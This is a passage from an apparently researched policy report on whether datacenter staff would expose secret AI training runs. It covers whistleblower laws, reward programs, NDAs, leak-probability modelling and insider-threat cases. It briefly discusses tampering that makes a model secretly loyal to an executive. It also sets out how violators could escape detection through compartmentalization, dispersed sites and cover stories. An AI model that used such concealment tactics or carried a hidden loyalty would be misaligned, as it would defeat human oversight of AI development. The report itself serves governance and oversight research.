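|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53's special protection | No, because her employer is not a frontier developer | Nothing | Nowhere |
| California, section 1102.5 | Yes, as the firm's employee; no, if she is self-employed | A suspected violation of law | A government agency or a superior |
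| New York, section 740 | Doubtful as the firm's employee; probably, if the datacenter hired her directly | A violation or specific danger in her employer's practices | Normally a supervisor, then a public body |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, in either case | A breach of the AI Act or other listed EU law | An internal channel or a public authority |
| Texas whistleblower statute | No, because she is not a public employee | Nothing | Nowhere |
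| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if Congress passes it | Probably | An AI-related violation, security vulnerability or specific danger | Her employer or the federal government |

In California she is better off as an employee of the maintenance firm, because the law protects employees but not freelancers. In New York she may be better off as a freelancer hired by the datacenter, because the datacenter would then be her employer and the hidden cluster could count as her employer's practice. If she worked for the maintenance firm, she would be reporting another company. She is unlikely to know about this difference between the states when she finds the chips.

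A maintenance firm's employee could also face retaliation from the manager of the datacenter where she works, who could cancel her entry badge or ask the firm to send someone else. The firm might then truthfully say that it has no other work for her. American laws aimed at "the employer" deal poorly with this. The EU directive covers more of it, because it also forbids blacklisting someone or cancelling a contract in retaliation, and protects the firm she works for.

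Before reporting, a datacenter worker could write down the hall, the date and the number of racks she saw in the course of her normal work. She should not open the tenant's files or copy its data. Those files and data could be stronger evidence, but laws that protect a disclosure do not necessarily excuse breaking into a system to get it.

### Rewards for reporting smuggled chips

At best, whistleblower protection returns people to the position they were in before they reported. The Bloomberg Government opinion article *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* argues that few workers can afford to risk their livelihoods and that whistleblowers need a way to recover their losses. The California and New York statutes let them do so only through a lawsuit, and neither offers a reward.

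The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, runs the best-known reward program for whistleblowers. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when their original information leads to penalties above $1 million. They do not have to be employees of the company, and they can stay anonymous by filing through a lawyer.

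A similar program would suit chip smuggling. The violation is clear-cut, the fines can be large, and the people who unpack servers and record serial numbers often work for small contractors. If the government collected $20 million from a smuggler, a technician whose tip started the case would receive between $2 million and $6 million under the SEC's terms, which could replace decades of wages.

Rewards are a much poorer fit for dangerous training. If a run is lawful, there is no fine to share. A single violation of SB 53 would not qualify under the SEC's terms either, because the maximum fine is $1 million and the SEC's program requires more than that. Large awards could also tempt a worker to wait while a violation grows. A program for AI training would need to offer fixed payments for early warnings, funded by someone other than the violator.

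The rules for running a whistleblower program can also undermine it. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes agency, runs a reward program for tips about money laundering and sanctions violations. In 2026 the National Whistleblower Center campaigned against FinCEN rules that, in its view, would nullify the law behind the program.

### Confidentiality agreements, trade secrets and clearances

A person with a legal right to report may still have signed a contract that seems to forbid it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 because he would not sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Such an agreement forbids criticism even when it reveals nothing confidential. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the case. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's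 office, cites such agreements as a main reason for his bill.

Kokotajlo's case is only partly comparable to a technician's. He had a large financial stake and a story that interested journalists. A contractor's employee rarely has equity to lose, but may have signed separate agreements with the maintenance firm, the datacenter and a tenant without keeping copies. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, but this ban does not apply to those other companies. Every site agreement could state clearly, at almost no cost, that it does not restrict reports to public authorities.

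Trade secret law is less of an obstacle to reporting than many workers may think. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. It covers contractors as well as employees. But it does not cover reports to journalists or warnings about dangers that are lawful.

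People with security clearances have much less freedom to report wrongdoing. They may be committing a crime if they give classified information to someone without clearance, even if it reveals wrongdoing. They have to report it through an approved channel, such as an agency's inspector general. The EU's whistleblower directive also leaves national rules on classified information in place.

Staff may not learn that such channels exist. An inspector general found that nondisclosure agreements at the National Security Agency lacked provisions on whistleblowers' rights (Wagner, *NSA's non-disclosure agreements lack whistleblower-rights provisions*, 2026). The Trump administration was meanwhile considering a standard nondisclosure agreement for the whole government. Democrats from Virginia have proposed letting federal whistleblowers sue if an agency disciplines them for breaking a nondisclosure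 agreement (Wagner, *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*, 2026). These rules could matter more than any AI law in a state-run AI project.

### How broad protection should be

Companies have good reasons to resist protecting everyone who enters a datacenter. Infrastructure staff often see only part of a project, so many of their suspicions will be wrong. The Institute for Law & AI acknowledges that SB 53's narrow definition has an advantage, because the people responsible for handling safety incidents are likely to make better-informed reports. A mistaken report could be expensive if it stopped a legitimate training run. At $2 per chip-hour, 32,500 idle H100s cost about $1.56 million a day.

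But that loss occurs only if someone stops the run before checking the report. An inspector could check a claim about 4,000 chips in hall 6 in an afternoon while the machines kept working. The law can also discourage careless claims. All the main statutes require reasonable grounds, and a New York court can make a worker pay the employer's legal costs if a lawsuit had no basis. And even a well-informed safety team may not know about a cluster that the developer's executives have hidden from it.

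Employers also fear that a worker who expects to be fired will file a report to gain protection. SB 53 allows a developer to discipline an employee for unrelated conduct, but the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that this was the reason, which can be hard if it kept poor records. A lower standard of proof would reduce this drawback of strong protection, but would also help companies that invent a reason for the discipline afterwards.

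Leaks are a more serious problem. A report about a cluster may reveal a customer's name and computing capacity, as well as the site's layout, which competitors, thieves or foreign governments could use. Protecting only reports made through official channels reduces this risk, and a technician rarely needs to hand over code or weights to show that a cluster exists. The agency that receives a report must also keep it secret. New York's RAISE Act exempts incident reports from public records requests, but SB 53 does not require confidentiality for reports to California's attorney general.

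Official channels are a poor safeguard if the agency ignores the report or takes part in the violation. SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. The EU's approach is better because it protects people who go public after an authority has failed to act, or when waiting would be too dangerous. To use the danger exception, though, a technician would have to show why some racks in a hall are a danger to the public.

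## Whether staff who know would speak

A technician with good legal protection may still stay silent about a suspicious cluster because she is unsure what she has seen or doesn't want to make trouble for her coworkers. Nobody seems to have measured how often infrastructure staff report suspicious AI workloads. The best evidence comes from laboratory experiments, corporate fraud cases and insiders' leaks of government secrets.

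### Knowing, suspecting and proving

Suppose a developer declares that a cluster runs a chatbot service but secretly trains a model on it. A facility engineer who sees the hall drawing full power all night has some reason for suspicion, but a busy chatbot could also explain the load. A reliability engineer who restarts the job after every failure probably knows that it is a training run, but may not know what the developer declared. Proving the violation to an outsider would require both the job records and the declaration. The people who have both are mostly managers, and some of them may have approved the deception.

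A worker who only suspects something will often ask a colleague and accept the answer, while one who knows has to decide whether to act. Getting proof may mean copying records from a system that logs every copy, so collecting the evidence can be riskier than making the report.

Whether anyone speaks also depends on motive and opportunity. Staff need a reason to report that outweighs what they could lose, as well as the necessary information and a safe way to give it to someone who can use it. In a datacenter, the people with a motive often lack the opportunity. Researchers who understand a training run may own shares in the company and have spent years on the project. A contractor who replaces cables may feel no attachment to the developer, but has little idea what the run is for.

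High pay, whether in shares or in construction overtime, weakens the motive to report. It can also keep workers from becoming suspicious, because people who depend on a site for a good living have little reason to ask questions about it.

Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) describe whistleblowing as a tradeoff between fairness and loyalty. A technician's loyalty may be to the crew rather than the AI company, since a report that shuts down a cluster could put everyone on the shift out of work. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes a survey of 150 people from many professions, who expected organizational factors to influence whistleblowing much more than they apparently do and were poor at predicting the importance of loyalty and concern for others. An operator that sets up a hotline and a clear policy may therefore get fewer reports than it expects if the crew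 sees using the hotline as a betrayal.

Fear discourages people from reporting and from gathering evidence. It probably most affects workers who are easy to replace, such as contractors whose entry badges a site manager can cancel.

Shared belief in a project can remove the motive to speak. A researcher who thinks a rival would otherwise build a more dangerous model may know everything about a forbidden training run and not consider it wrong. Developers don't usually choose electricians for their views on AI, so infrastructure staff may be less committed to the mission. In a state project, patriotism could remove their motive too, much as Microsoft executives reportedly suspected it had for some employees in the Unit 8200 case.

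Compartmentalization limits what people know and can prove, but it doesn't change their motives. A violator could do it with little effort in a datacenter, because the work is already divided among several jobs and companies.

### What people say they would do, and what they do

Psychologists at a Dutch university tested how people respond to an unethical request from someone in authority. An experimenter asked 149 participants to write a message supporting a sensory deprivation study that seemed likely to distress its subjects. Participants could report the study to an ethics committee by ticking a box on a form and putting it in a mailbox. Of the participants, 77% complied, 14% refused and 9% reported the study. The psychologists asked another 138 people what they would do in this situation, and only 4% expected to comply.

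A survey in which datacenter staff promise to report a dangerous run would therefore be weak evidence that they would. The experiment is also little help to an employer that wants to screen out potential whistleblowers, since the psychologists found no significant personality differences among those who complied, those who refused and those who reported.

A later experiment had a much higher rate of reporting. Bartuli, Djawadi and Fahr (2016) put students in 111 pairs, each with a "manager" and an "employee". The managers could keep money intended for charity, and 88 did. Of the 88 employees paired with them, 33 (37.5%) reported their manager, even though doing so cost both players money. Unlike the Dutch psychologists, Bartuli and colleagues found a link between reporting and a personality trait, honesty-humility, so screening staff for that trait might work after all.

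The two experiments differ in how clear the wrongdoing was. Keeping a charity's money is obviously wrong, whereas the Dutch participants had to decide whether the request was wrong. A technician looking at an undeclared workload is closer to the Dutch participants. No participant in either experiment risked a career, so both rates are probably higher than a datacenter could expect from staff with the same information.

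### Who exposes corporate fraud

Some employees report corporate fraud even though doing so puts their jobs at risk. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the alleged fraud. Employees were first in 17% of cases, auditors in 10% and the SEC in 7%. Dyck and colleagues partly attribute this to access, since employees come across evidence in their normal work.

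Many of these employees suffered for speaking up. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. Many told journalists they would not do it again. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower did not identify themselves individually.

Money seems to have made a large difference. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% in other industries. The American government pays for a great deal of healthcare, and a federal law gives people who expose fraud against the government between 15% and 30% of the money it recovers. Successful claimants in the sample received $46.7 million on average. Industries differ in other ways, but the gap remained when Dyck and colleagues controlled for some of these differences. They found no evidence that the employee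 protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect. This finding isn't conclusive, because their sample ends only two years after that law, but it is a reason to doubt that legal protection alone would persuade many technicians to report.

Tips are even more important in the cases that professional fraud examiners investigate. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips led to the discovery of 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees provided 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Employees were therefore the source in roughly 24% of all cases. The vendor share is encouraging for datacenters, where many people on site work for other companies.

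But these were frauds against the employer, such as theft and false invoices. An employee who reports a secret training run, unlike one who reports a thief, is exposing something the company wanted. Even though the employers were the victims, only 54% of cases went to law enforcement. The corporate frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied are a better comparison because they usually involved management.

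Both samples also leave out undiscovered frauds, so neither can show how likely someone who knows of wrongdoing is to report it. Employees could expose 17% of known frauds and still stay silent about nearly all the frauds they see.

Detection is also discouragingly slow. A typical fraud in the ACFE cases went undetected for 12 months. By then, a 90-day training run would have been over for nine months, and the developer could have copied the finished model to another country.

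### Disclosures from AI companies

Staff of AI companies do speak to outsiders, mostly anonymously. *Anonymous Sources*, by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports insiders at AI companies, describes 30 selected cases between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of which concerned AI safety. According to AIWI, insiders made more anonymous disclosures in that year than named ones in nearly a decade. Most insiders went to the press. For example, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing described how the company had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days.

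Hardly any of these cases involve infrastructure. The only clear example among those AIWI describes in detail is about Stargate. Three people involved in the project disclosed that, six months after its announcement at the White House, it had completed no datacenter deals and raised none of its promised $500 billion. The two electricians who described conditions at Abilene to Chow were concerned about their own workplace. Neither case involved an unauthorized run, so neither shows that a technician would report a customer's workload.

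A disclosure by workers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is more encouraging. More than 30 current and former workers told Business Insider that users had asked the company's chatbot, Grok, for child sexual abuse material. These workers were annotators, who review and label text and images to improve a model, rather than senior researchers. They had seen the requests themselves and needed no technical knowledge to recognize the harm. Infrastructure staff might speak in similar numbers if they saw equally plain evidence of wrongdoing, but chip counts and power readings seldom provide it.

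The AI companies also have new ways to find the source of a leak. OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to the company's internal messages, email and documents, according to reporting collected by AIWI. Staff gave it published news articles, and it searched for employees who had access to the leaked information. Such a tool would work best against infrastructure staff when very few of them know a secret. If an article mentions 4,000 chips in hall 6 and only five technicians have worked there, the company could narrow its search to those five even without the tool.

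### A simple model of leaks

The effect of numbers and time is easy to calculate if people decide independently whether to speak. Let *p* be the chance that a person who knows a secret discloses it in a given year, *N* the number of people who know, and *t* the number of years. The chance of at least one disclosure is:

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N* × *t*</sup>

With 300 people, two years and a *p* of 0.1%, this gives 1 − 0.999<sup>600</sup>, or about 45%. With 30 people it gives 6%.

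The difficulty is choosing *p*. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated it from three secrets that insiders eventually exposed:

- PRISM, an internet surveillance program of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which stayed secret for about six years among at most 30,000 people
- the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis, which lasted 25 years with at most 6,700 people
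- unreliable forensic work at the FBI, which lasted six years with at most 500 people

Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. This gives a *p* of about 4 in a million for PRISM and Tuskegee and 245 in a million for the FBI. Unlike the formula above, his caps the expected number of leaks at one a year. At the values of *p* he estimated, the two formulas give nearly the same results for a few hundred people, but his gives lower chances when *p* is large. With 300 people and a *p* of 1%, it gives about an 85% chance of a leak over two years instead of 99.8%. The table uses the simpler formula above.

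| Yearly chance that each person speaks (*p*) | 30 people, two years | 300 people, two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% (PRISM, as estimated by Grimes) | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 0.0245% (FBI, as estimated by Grimes) | 1.5% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 45% |
| 1% | 45% | 99.8% |

On the lower of these two estimates, a few hundred people could keep a secret almost indefinitely. But Grimes deliberately chose high values for *N*, which make *p* too low. His figure of 30,000 for PRISM is the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the program. In the FBI case, he counted 500 forensic staff, although only 28 examiners did the microscopic hair analysis at the center of the scandal. If those 28 were the only people who knew, the same calculation gives a *p* of about 0.44%. At that rate, the chance of a leak within two years is 93% for 300 people and 23% for 30.

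Grimes also acknowledges a bias in the other direction, since he used only exposed secrets and people may have kept others much better. Three cases are too few to determine *p*, but between 0.1% and 1% seems a reasonable guess for company employees who really understand that they are looking at a violation. It would be much lower for a carefully chosen team in a state project.

A short run leaves less time for a leak. In three months, the chance that at least one of 300 people leaks is about 7% if *p* is 0.1% and 53% if *p* is 1%. People can still speak after the run ends, but a leak then may lead to a fine and won't prevent the training.

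### Why the real chance may be lower

Coworkers do not decide independently, since they share an employer and often an opinion of the project. Suppose 300 people have an average *p* of 0.1%. If they decided independently, the chance of a leak within two years would be 45%. But if there is a 90% chance that the whole group is loyal and nobody will ever speak, and a 10% chance that each person has a *p* of 1%, the average is the same and the chance of a leak falls to about 10%. Adding more people from the same group would hardly raise it. Staff are a better check at a site with several employers, because an Oracle technician and a security contractor are less likely to share loyalties.

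A violator can also limit the secret to a small, vetted group, which reduces both *N* and *p*. Its members would be the most trusted, have the most to lose, and know that investigators of a leak would have only a handful of suspects. A company has fewer ways to vet and watch its staff than a state does, but it can give the sensitive work to long-serving employees with valuable shares.

Finally, a disclosure may achieve nothing. Grimes recounts that between 1992 and 1997 Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors at the FBI about faulty forensic tests, and they ignored him. The scandal came out in 1998. If only one report in ten persuades anybody, a *p* of 1% has the same effect as a *p* of 0.1%, and the chance that 300 people expose a violation within two years falls from 99.8% to 45%.

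Documents make a report much harder to dismiss. One of AIWI's cases began when an anonymous Meta employee revealed a 200-page internal policy that let chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was real and revised it, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies. A technician's account of a busy hall would be easier to deny, but similar accounts from two people with different employers might persuade an inspector to visit.

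### How many people would know

The contributor lists that Baker and colleagues counted are the best public guide to the size of a model's development team. Some contributors are listed as "core", and they probably know more about the training. The table applies the leak model to both groups over two years, with a *p* of 0.1%.

| Model | Core contributors | Chance of a leak | All contributors | Chance of a leak |
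|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (without Microsoft's staff) | 85 | 16% | 287 | 44% |
| Llama 3 | 222 | 36% | 529 | 65% |
| Gemini | 712 | 76% | 1,254 | 92% |

The companies define a contributor differently, so the gap between GPT-4 and Gemini may be a poor guide to how many people each model needed. The lists also cover projects that were not secret, so the companies had no reason to limit the team. A secret run might need far fewer people, particularly if it reused software and methods from an approved one.

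The number of infrastructure staff who would know about a violation depends on what it is. Hundreds of people would know that an undeclared datacenter exists, but the people who could recognize an undeclared workload on a known cluster are mainly those who schedule jobs and keep them running. If there were 30 of them, a *p* of 0.1% would give a 6% chance of a leak in two years, and a *p* of 1% would give 45%. The rest of a large site's staff add little to that chance unless they can compare what they see with a declaration.

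A violator could also divide a run among many small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. But using more sites may bring more people into the secret. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, considers a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations on hidden groups of 16 H100s, each behind the electricity meter of a larger business. Finishing it within two years would take about 130 sites. A technician would need to visit each site about once a year, so one or two full-time technicians could maintain all of them.

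If each person who knows about the run has a 1% chance per year of exposing it, two technicians have only a 4% chance of exposing it within two years. If one person at the host business at each of the 130 sites also knew, the chance would rise to about 93%. With a 0.1% chance per person per year, that larger group's chance would be 23%. Parshall adds that electricians, internet providers and facilities workers might notice an unusual installation. But the violator could tell all of these people that the machines were mining cryptocurrency, and most would have no reason to doubt it.

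*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is more optimistic about technicians. It argues that a violator running a network of tens of thousands of sites could never guarantee the silence of everyone who visited them. Parshall's figures suggest both arguments can be right, because they concern runs of different sizes. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations that respected the memory limits in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would need nearly 34,000 sites. If one or two technicians can cover 130 sites, the network would need roughly 260 to 520 technicians. With a *p* of 0.1%, the chance that at least one of them exposes it within two years would be 41% to 65%. A violator could not count on secrecy, but might still think the risk worth taking.

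Hidden sites also need people to buy the equipment. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) puts the cost of secretly training a model on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B under the draft treaty's limits at roughly $441 million. Accountants and suppliers would handle that money, and they may be more likely than a visiting technician to learn who is paying for the whole network.

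### Fewer people as AI does more of the work

AI systems are taking over some engineering work, so future violations may need fewer accomplices. Baker and colleagues expect this to weaken checks that depend on staff, although people may still lead, oversee AI systems, and build and maintain datacenters. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes an extreme case in which a small group uses AI to develop weapons, with no human workers who could report the group.

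Automation is likely to affect the most useful witnesses first. Schedulers and reliability engineers know most about a workload and do much of their job in software. Hardware technicians, electricians and guards work with their hands or have to be on site, so they may keep their jobs longer, but they know much less about what the chips are doing. A datacenter could keep most of its staff and still lose nearly everyone who could recognize an undeclared run. If the number of people who understood the workload fell from 30 to 5, the chance of a leak within two years at a *p* of 1% would fall from 45% to about 10%.

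As a possible replacement, Baker and colleagues suggest rules that make developers train their AI engineering systems to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A violator could remove this behavior, but the people who removed it would then know about the violation. This would probably add only a few potential whistleblowers, all of them trusted by the violator with a very sensitive task. False reports would also be a problem, since an AI system could mistake a permitted run for a forbidden one thousands of times a day.

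Operators could partly offset the loss by showing declarations to the remaining staff. Some of the people who maintain power and cooling could then become useful observers.

### Secrets that states have kept

Large state projects have kept secrets from the public for years. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. The FBI checked their backgrounds, and strict compartmentalization kept most of them from learning that they were working on an atomic bomb. The American public found out only when the United States used one. Soviet spies had learned a great deal by then, so the project was much better at preventing whistleblowing than espionage.

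The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program is a closer parallel to a violation of an AI treaty. The country joined the 1972 convention banning such weapons, then expanded its program, partly through a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. Western governments had suspicions but no insider's account from the center of the program until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. If the program had 30,000 staff and an even chance of exposure over 15 years, the leak model gives a *p* of about 1.5 in a million. Many of the staff knew only a small part of the work, so the rate among those who understood it was higher. Even so, the program continued for well over a decade despite employing tens of thousands of people.

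Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, did speak. He secretly took photographs there and, after losing his job, gave them and a detailed description to the Sunday Times, which published the story in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. The photographs allowed outside experts to judge his account, which they could not have done from a bare claim.

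Edward Snowden, who exposed PRISM, was also a kind of infrastructure worker, a contractor who had been a systems administrator. He took documents that explained the program. Both men show that technical staff will sometimes make enormous personal sacrifices to speak. But both had evidence of what the project was for. A systems administrator on an AI cluster might be able to get such evidence, but a technician who replaces power supplies probably could not.

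Estimates for a covert AI project are still very uncertain. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a follow-up to a scenario in which governments agree to slow AI development, calls the group's modeling of covert projects a best guess about which its members had different intuitions. A reader's comment under the post quotes the model's estimate that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began a year before such an agreement. The median is apparently equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance of later detection.

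At 40% utilization, that many chips could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about two days, so staff would have almost no time to report a run before it ended. Their best chance would come earlier, while the state was collecting the chips and building a site for them. At the staffing ratio of a Fairwater-sized site (550 staff for 200,000 chips), the project would need about 4,100 permanent workers. If one in twenty understood what the project was for, the chance that at least one of them spoke within a year would be about 19% with a *p* of 0.1% and 87% with a *p* of 1%. With the *p* that Grimes calculated for PRISM, the chance would be less than 0.1%.

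## Staff as a security risk

Staff with enough access to notice a violation can also commit one. A reliability engineer who can restart a training job can also ruin it, and an administrator who can find out what a job is may be able to copy the model's weights. An employee who schedules jobs could help a violator by recording a secret training run as inference. Security specialists call this risk from people with legitimate access an insider threat. Companies reduce it mainly by vetting and watching their staff, and both can make staff less likely to report what they see.

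Few cases at AI datacenters are public. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports that the consultancy Gladstone AI heard of one attack on an American company's AI datacenter in which the attackers stole intellectual property. It is unclear whether an insider helped them.

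### Why insiders do it

Careless staff can cause harm without meaning to. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) uses a US government definition of insider risk that includes unintentional harm, such as a technician holding a door open for a stranger. Training prevents some of these mistakes.

Bribery works best on people who need money. A worker paid $18 an hour earns less than $400,000 in ten years, while a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A thief could therefore offer that worker ten years' pay and still spend far less than it costs to develop the model.

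Coerced insiders act because someone threatens them or their family, or because a government orders them to. A background check done before the threat will not reveal it. They most need a way to tell their employer about the threat without losing their jobs.

Ideologically committed insiders act out of loyalty to a country or because of their beliefs about AI. They might steal a model to make it public or sabotage a training run to slow its developer. Higher pay is unlikely to stop them. These insiders can be hard to distinguish from whistleblowers, who may hold the same beliefs but disclose wrongdoing and take only what they need to show it.

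*AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden tampering with AI models, rates insider threats as "moderately likely". The potential insiders it lists include people with personal grievances, as well as executives, who may be tempted to make a very powerful model secretly loyal to themselves. An executive may also control the monitoring that is supposed to catch insiders.

### Cases at Google and ByteDance

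In the best-documented case, Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who worked on software for the company's AI datacenters, copied more than a thousand confidential files about its chips and clusters while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) discusses the case alongside the limits of background checks.

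According to prosecutors, Ding did most of the copying between May 2022 and May 2023. Google noticed a further upload in December 2023, then learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a startup. It found the main theft only when it then searched its older network records, which had contained the evidence for more than a year.

In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had fired an intern who it said had "maliciously interfered" with model training (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*). The intern, a doctoral student in the commercial technology team, was apparently unhappy with how the company allocated resources, according to Quinn's *ByteDance Sacks Intern After AI Interference*. ByteDance had dismissed him in August, but the public heard about it only when rumors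 spread on Chinese social media two months later. The company has not publicly explained how it discovered the interference.

The size of the damage is also in dispute. According to Computing's *ByteDance fires intern for sabotage of AI project*, ByteDance denied rumors that the intern had disrupted 8,000 GPUs and said reports of losses in the millions of dollars were exaggerated. At $2 per chip-hour, 8,000 chips would have to sit idle for about 26 days to lose the $10 million given in one of these reports. A loss that large would mean the sabotage went unnoticed for weeks, which is possible because training jobs also fail for many innocent reasons.

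### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft engineers in China had helped maintain US Defense Department computer systems for nearly a decade. The department did not allow foreigners to access the sensitive data in these systems, so Microsoft used "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances. An engineer filed a request, met an escort on a video call and sent commands, which the escort entered into the government's system.

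The escorts had clearances but often lacked the skills to judge the commands. One escort told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." One Microsoft contractor advertised the job starting at $18 an hour and listed particular technical skills only as desirable. Its team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these sessions a month.

Microsoft said that the engineers had no direct access to customer systems, that escorts received training, and that an internal review checked requests. A former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system argued that an escort at least provided a recording and a witness. ProPublica did not establish that anyone had used the arrangement for an attack.

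Even so, a supervisor who doesn't understand a command can record it but can't judge whether to allow it. US guidance on maintenance already said that escorts should be "technically qualified" as well as cleared. Defense officials had raised the possibility of hiring Americans to maintain the system directly, but a former Microsoft manager said the cost ruled this out. Operators of AI datacenters face the same temptation to save money, because having a guard escort a visiting engineer costs far less than having another engineer do it.

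The case is also a rare example of infrastructure staff helping to expose a provider's practices. People involved had warned Microsoft that the arrangement was risky, but the company expanded it. A copy of its security plan obtained by ProPublica did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China. Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work after current and former workers, some of them anonymous, spoke to reporters. ProPublica later reported that in September 2025 the Pentagon banned its technology suppliers from using staff in China on its systems and required records of any maintenance by foreign engineers.

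### The usual safeguards and their costs

Lee (2025) found that governments mostly treated AI datacenters like any other datacenter and had no separate security requirements for them. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adapts a US government catalogue of security measures to AI. It is meant to protect models from the most capable states, which might spend up to $1 billion on a single operation.

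Vetting examines people before they get access. The draft sorts jobs into five levels and requires everyone to complete a long disclosure form modeled on the one for government clearances. People at the top two levels also go through interviews, and the company repeats the screening every 13 to 18 months. This process delays hiring and intrudes on people's private lives. Thiergart and colleagues also acknowledge that private vetting is inherently limited and that companies may need the government's help.

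Least-privilege access lets people reach only the systems their jobs require. It limits what a thief can take, but repairs take longer when an engineer has to request access at night. Someone also has to remove old permissions when people change jobs.

Two-person approval requires a second person to agree to a sensitive action. The draft standard goes further in the most secure areas, where two fully vetted people must be present at all times. Staffing one hall this way takes 336 hours of work a week, or about nine full-time employees. At an assumed $150,000 each, they would cost about $1.35 million a year, roughly a quarter of 1% of the annual rental value of 32,500 H100s. Delays could cost more, since each hour that a stopped job waits for the second person wastes $65,000 of chip time.

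Logs are most useful if the people they record can't edit them. Companies usually prevent this by immediately sending a copy to a system that another team runs. They then have to pay for that team and for someone to read the logs. Google apparently read its logs too late in Ding's case.

Rotating staff between jobs makes a corrupt arrangement harder to keep up, and a successor may find signs of it. But an engineer new to a cluster will take longer to diagnose faults and may mistake an ordinary one for sabotage.

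Nuclear weapons programs combine most of these measures. The US Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program covers people with unescorted access to nuclear explosives and certain materials. It requires a medical assessment, a supervisor's review and a security review each year, as well as random drug and alcohol tests. Participants must also report colleagues who seem unreliable. The US military's two-person rule for nuclear weapons requires each person to be able to recognize an incorrect or unauthorized step, which many digital escorts could not do.

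An AI company could copy that requirement more easily than the rest. Nuclear procedures change slowly, while engineers alter training software every day and contractors come and go. Strict screening doesn't guarantee that people will report each other. In January 2014, the US Air Force disclosed that dozens of its nuclear missile officers had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating and not reported it. Investigators discovered the cheating while looking into illegal drugs.

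### How security can weaken reporting

The conflict between security and reporting rests on three premises:

1. Monitoring staff deters or catches some thieves.
2. The same monitoring can identify whistleblowers.
3. Staff who expect their employer to identify them are less likely to report.

If all three are true, a company that tightens its monitoring may lose reports as well as thieves.

The evidence for the first premise is mostly indirect. Google's records helped to convict Ding but did not deter him, and nobody can count the thefts that monitoring prevented. Still, it is hard to see how a company could investigate a theft without records. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) reports that the US government monitors user activity on all its classified networks.

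The second premise is well supported. OpenAI reportedly uses a version of ChatGPT to trace leaks, and it would identify someone who reported a danger as easily as someone who sold a secret. It is unclear whether the tool has caught anyone, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*. An employer's monitoring would also cover most potential whistleblowers. In at least 90% of the cases in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), the whistleblowers were employees of the organization responsible for the wrongdoing.

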